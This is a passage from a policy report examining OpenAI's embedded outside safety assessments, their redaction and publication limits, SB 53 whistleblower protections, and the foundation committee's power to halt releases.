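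Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI fired them for allegedly sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration, which could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside assessors among the recipients.

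#### Limits on publication

OpenAI can redact confidential information before an outside assessor such as Apollo publishes its findings. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

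These terms are better than a simple veto over the report, because a reader will at least know that something is missing. But the reader still can't judge how serious the omission is. "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about monitoring" could refer to a minor misunderstanding or a major failure.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a first project of only six weeks. A longer project planned for early 2027 would include information on how test results affect release decisions. This would bring an outsider much closer to checking the release commitment itself, since a developer can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

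Goodfire has the least independent role of the four, because it will help OpenAI debug and align its models. That work may well make the models safer, but it also leaves Goodfire poorly placed to certify them.

thezvi also points out that none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the question SB 53 makes legally important, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex turned on it. If Illinois' annual audits test compliance with a developer's framework, they could supply from 2028 what these agreements leave out.

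#### A committee that can stop a release

Unlike the assessors, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even one that the company's own thresholds would allow. The committee is outside OpenAI's management, and OpenAI agreed to these powers with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, calls the July incident the arrangement's most significant test so far.

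The committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so it is less independent than a regulator. It also depends on management for most of its information. OpenAI could reduce that dependence by having the assessors send their unredacted reports directly to the committee, which can act on the evidence. This would not require OpenAI to publish any secrets.
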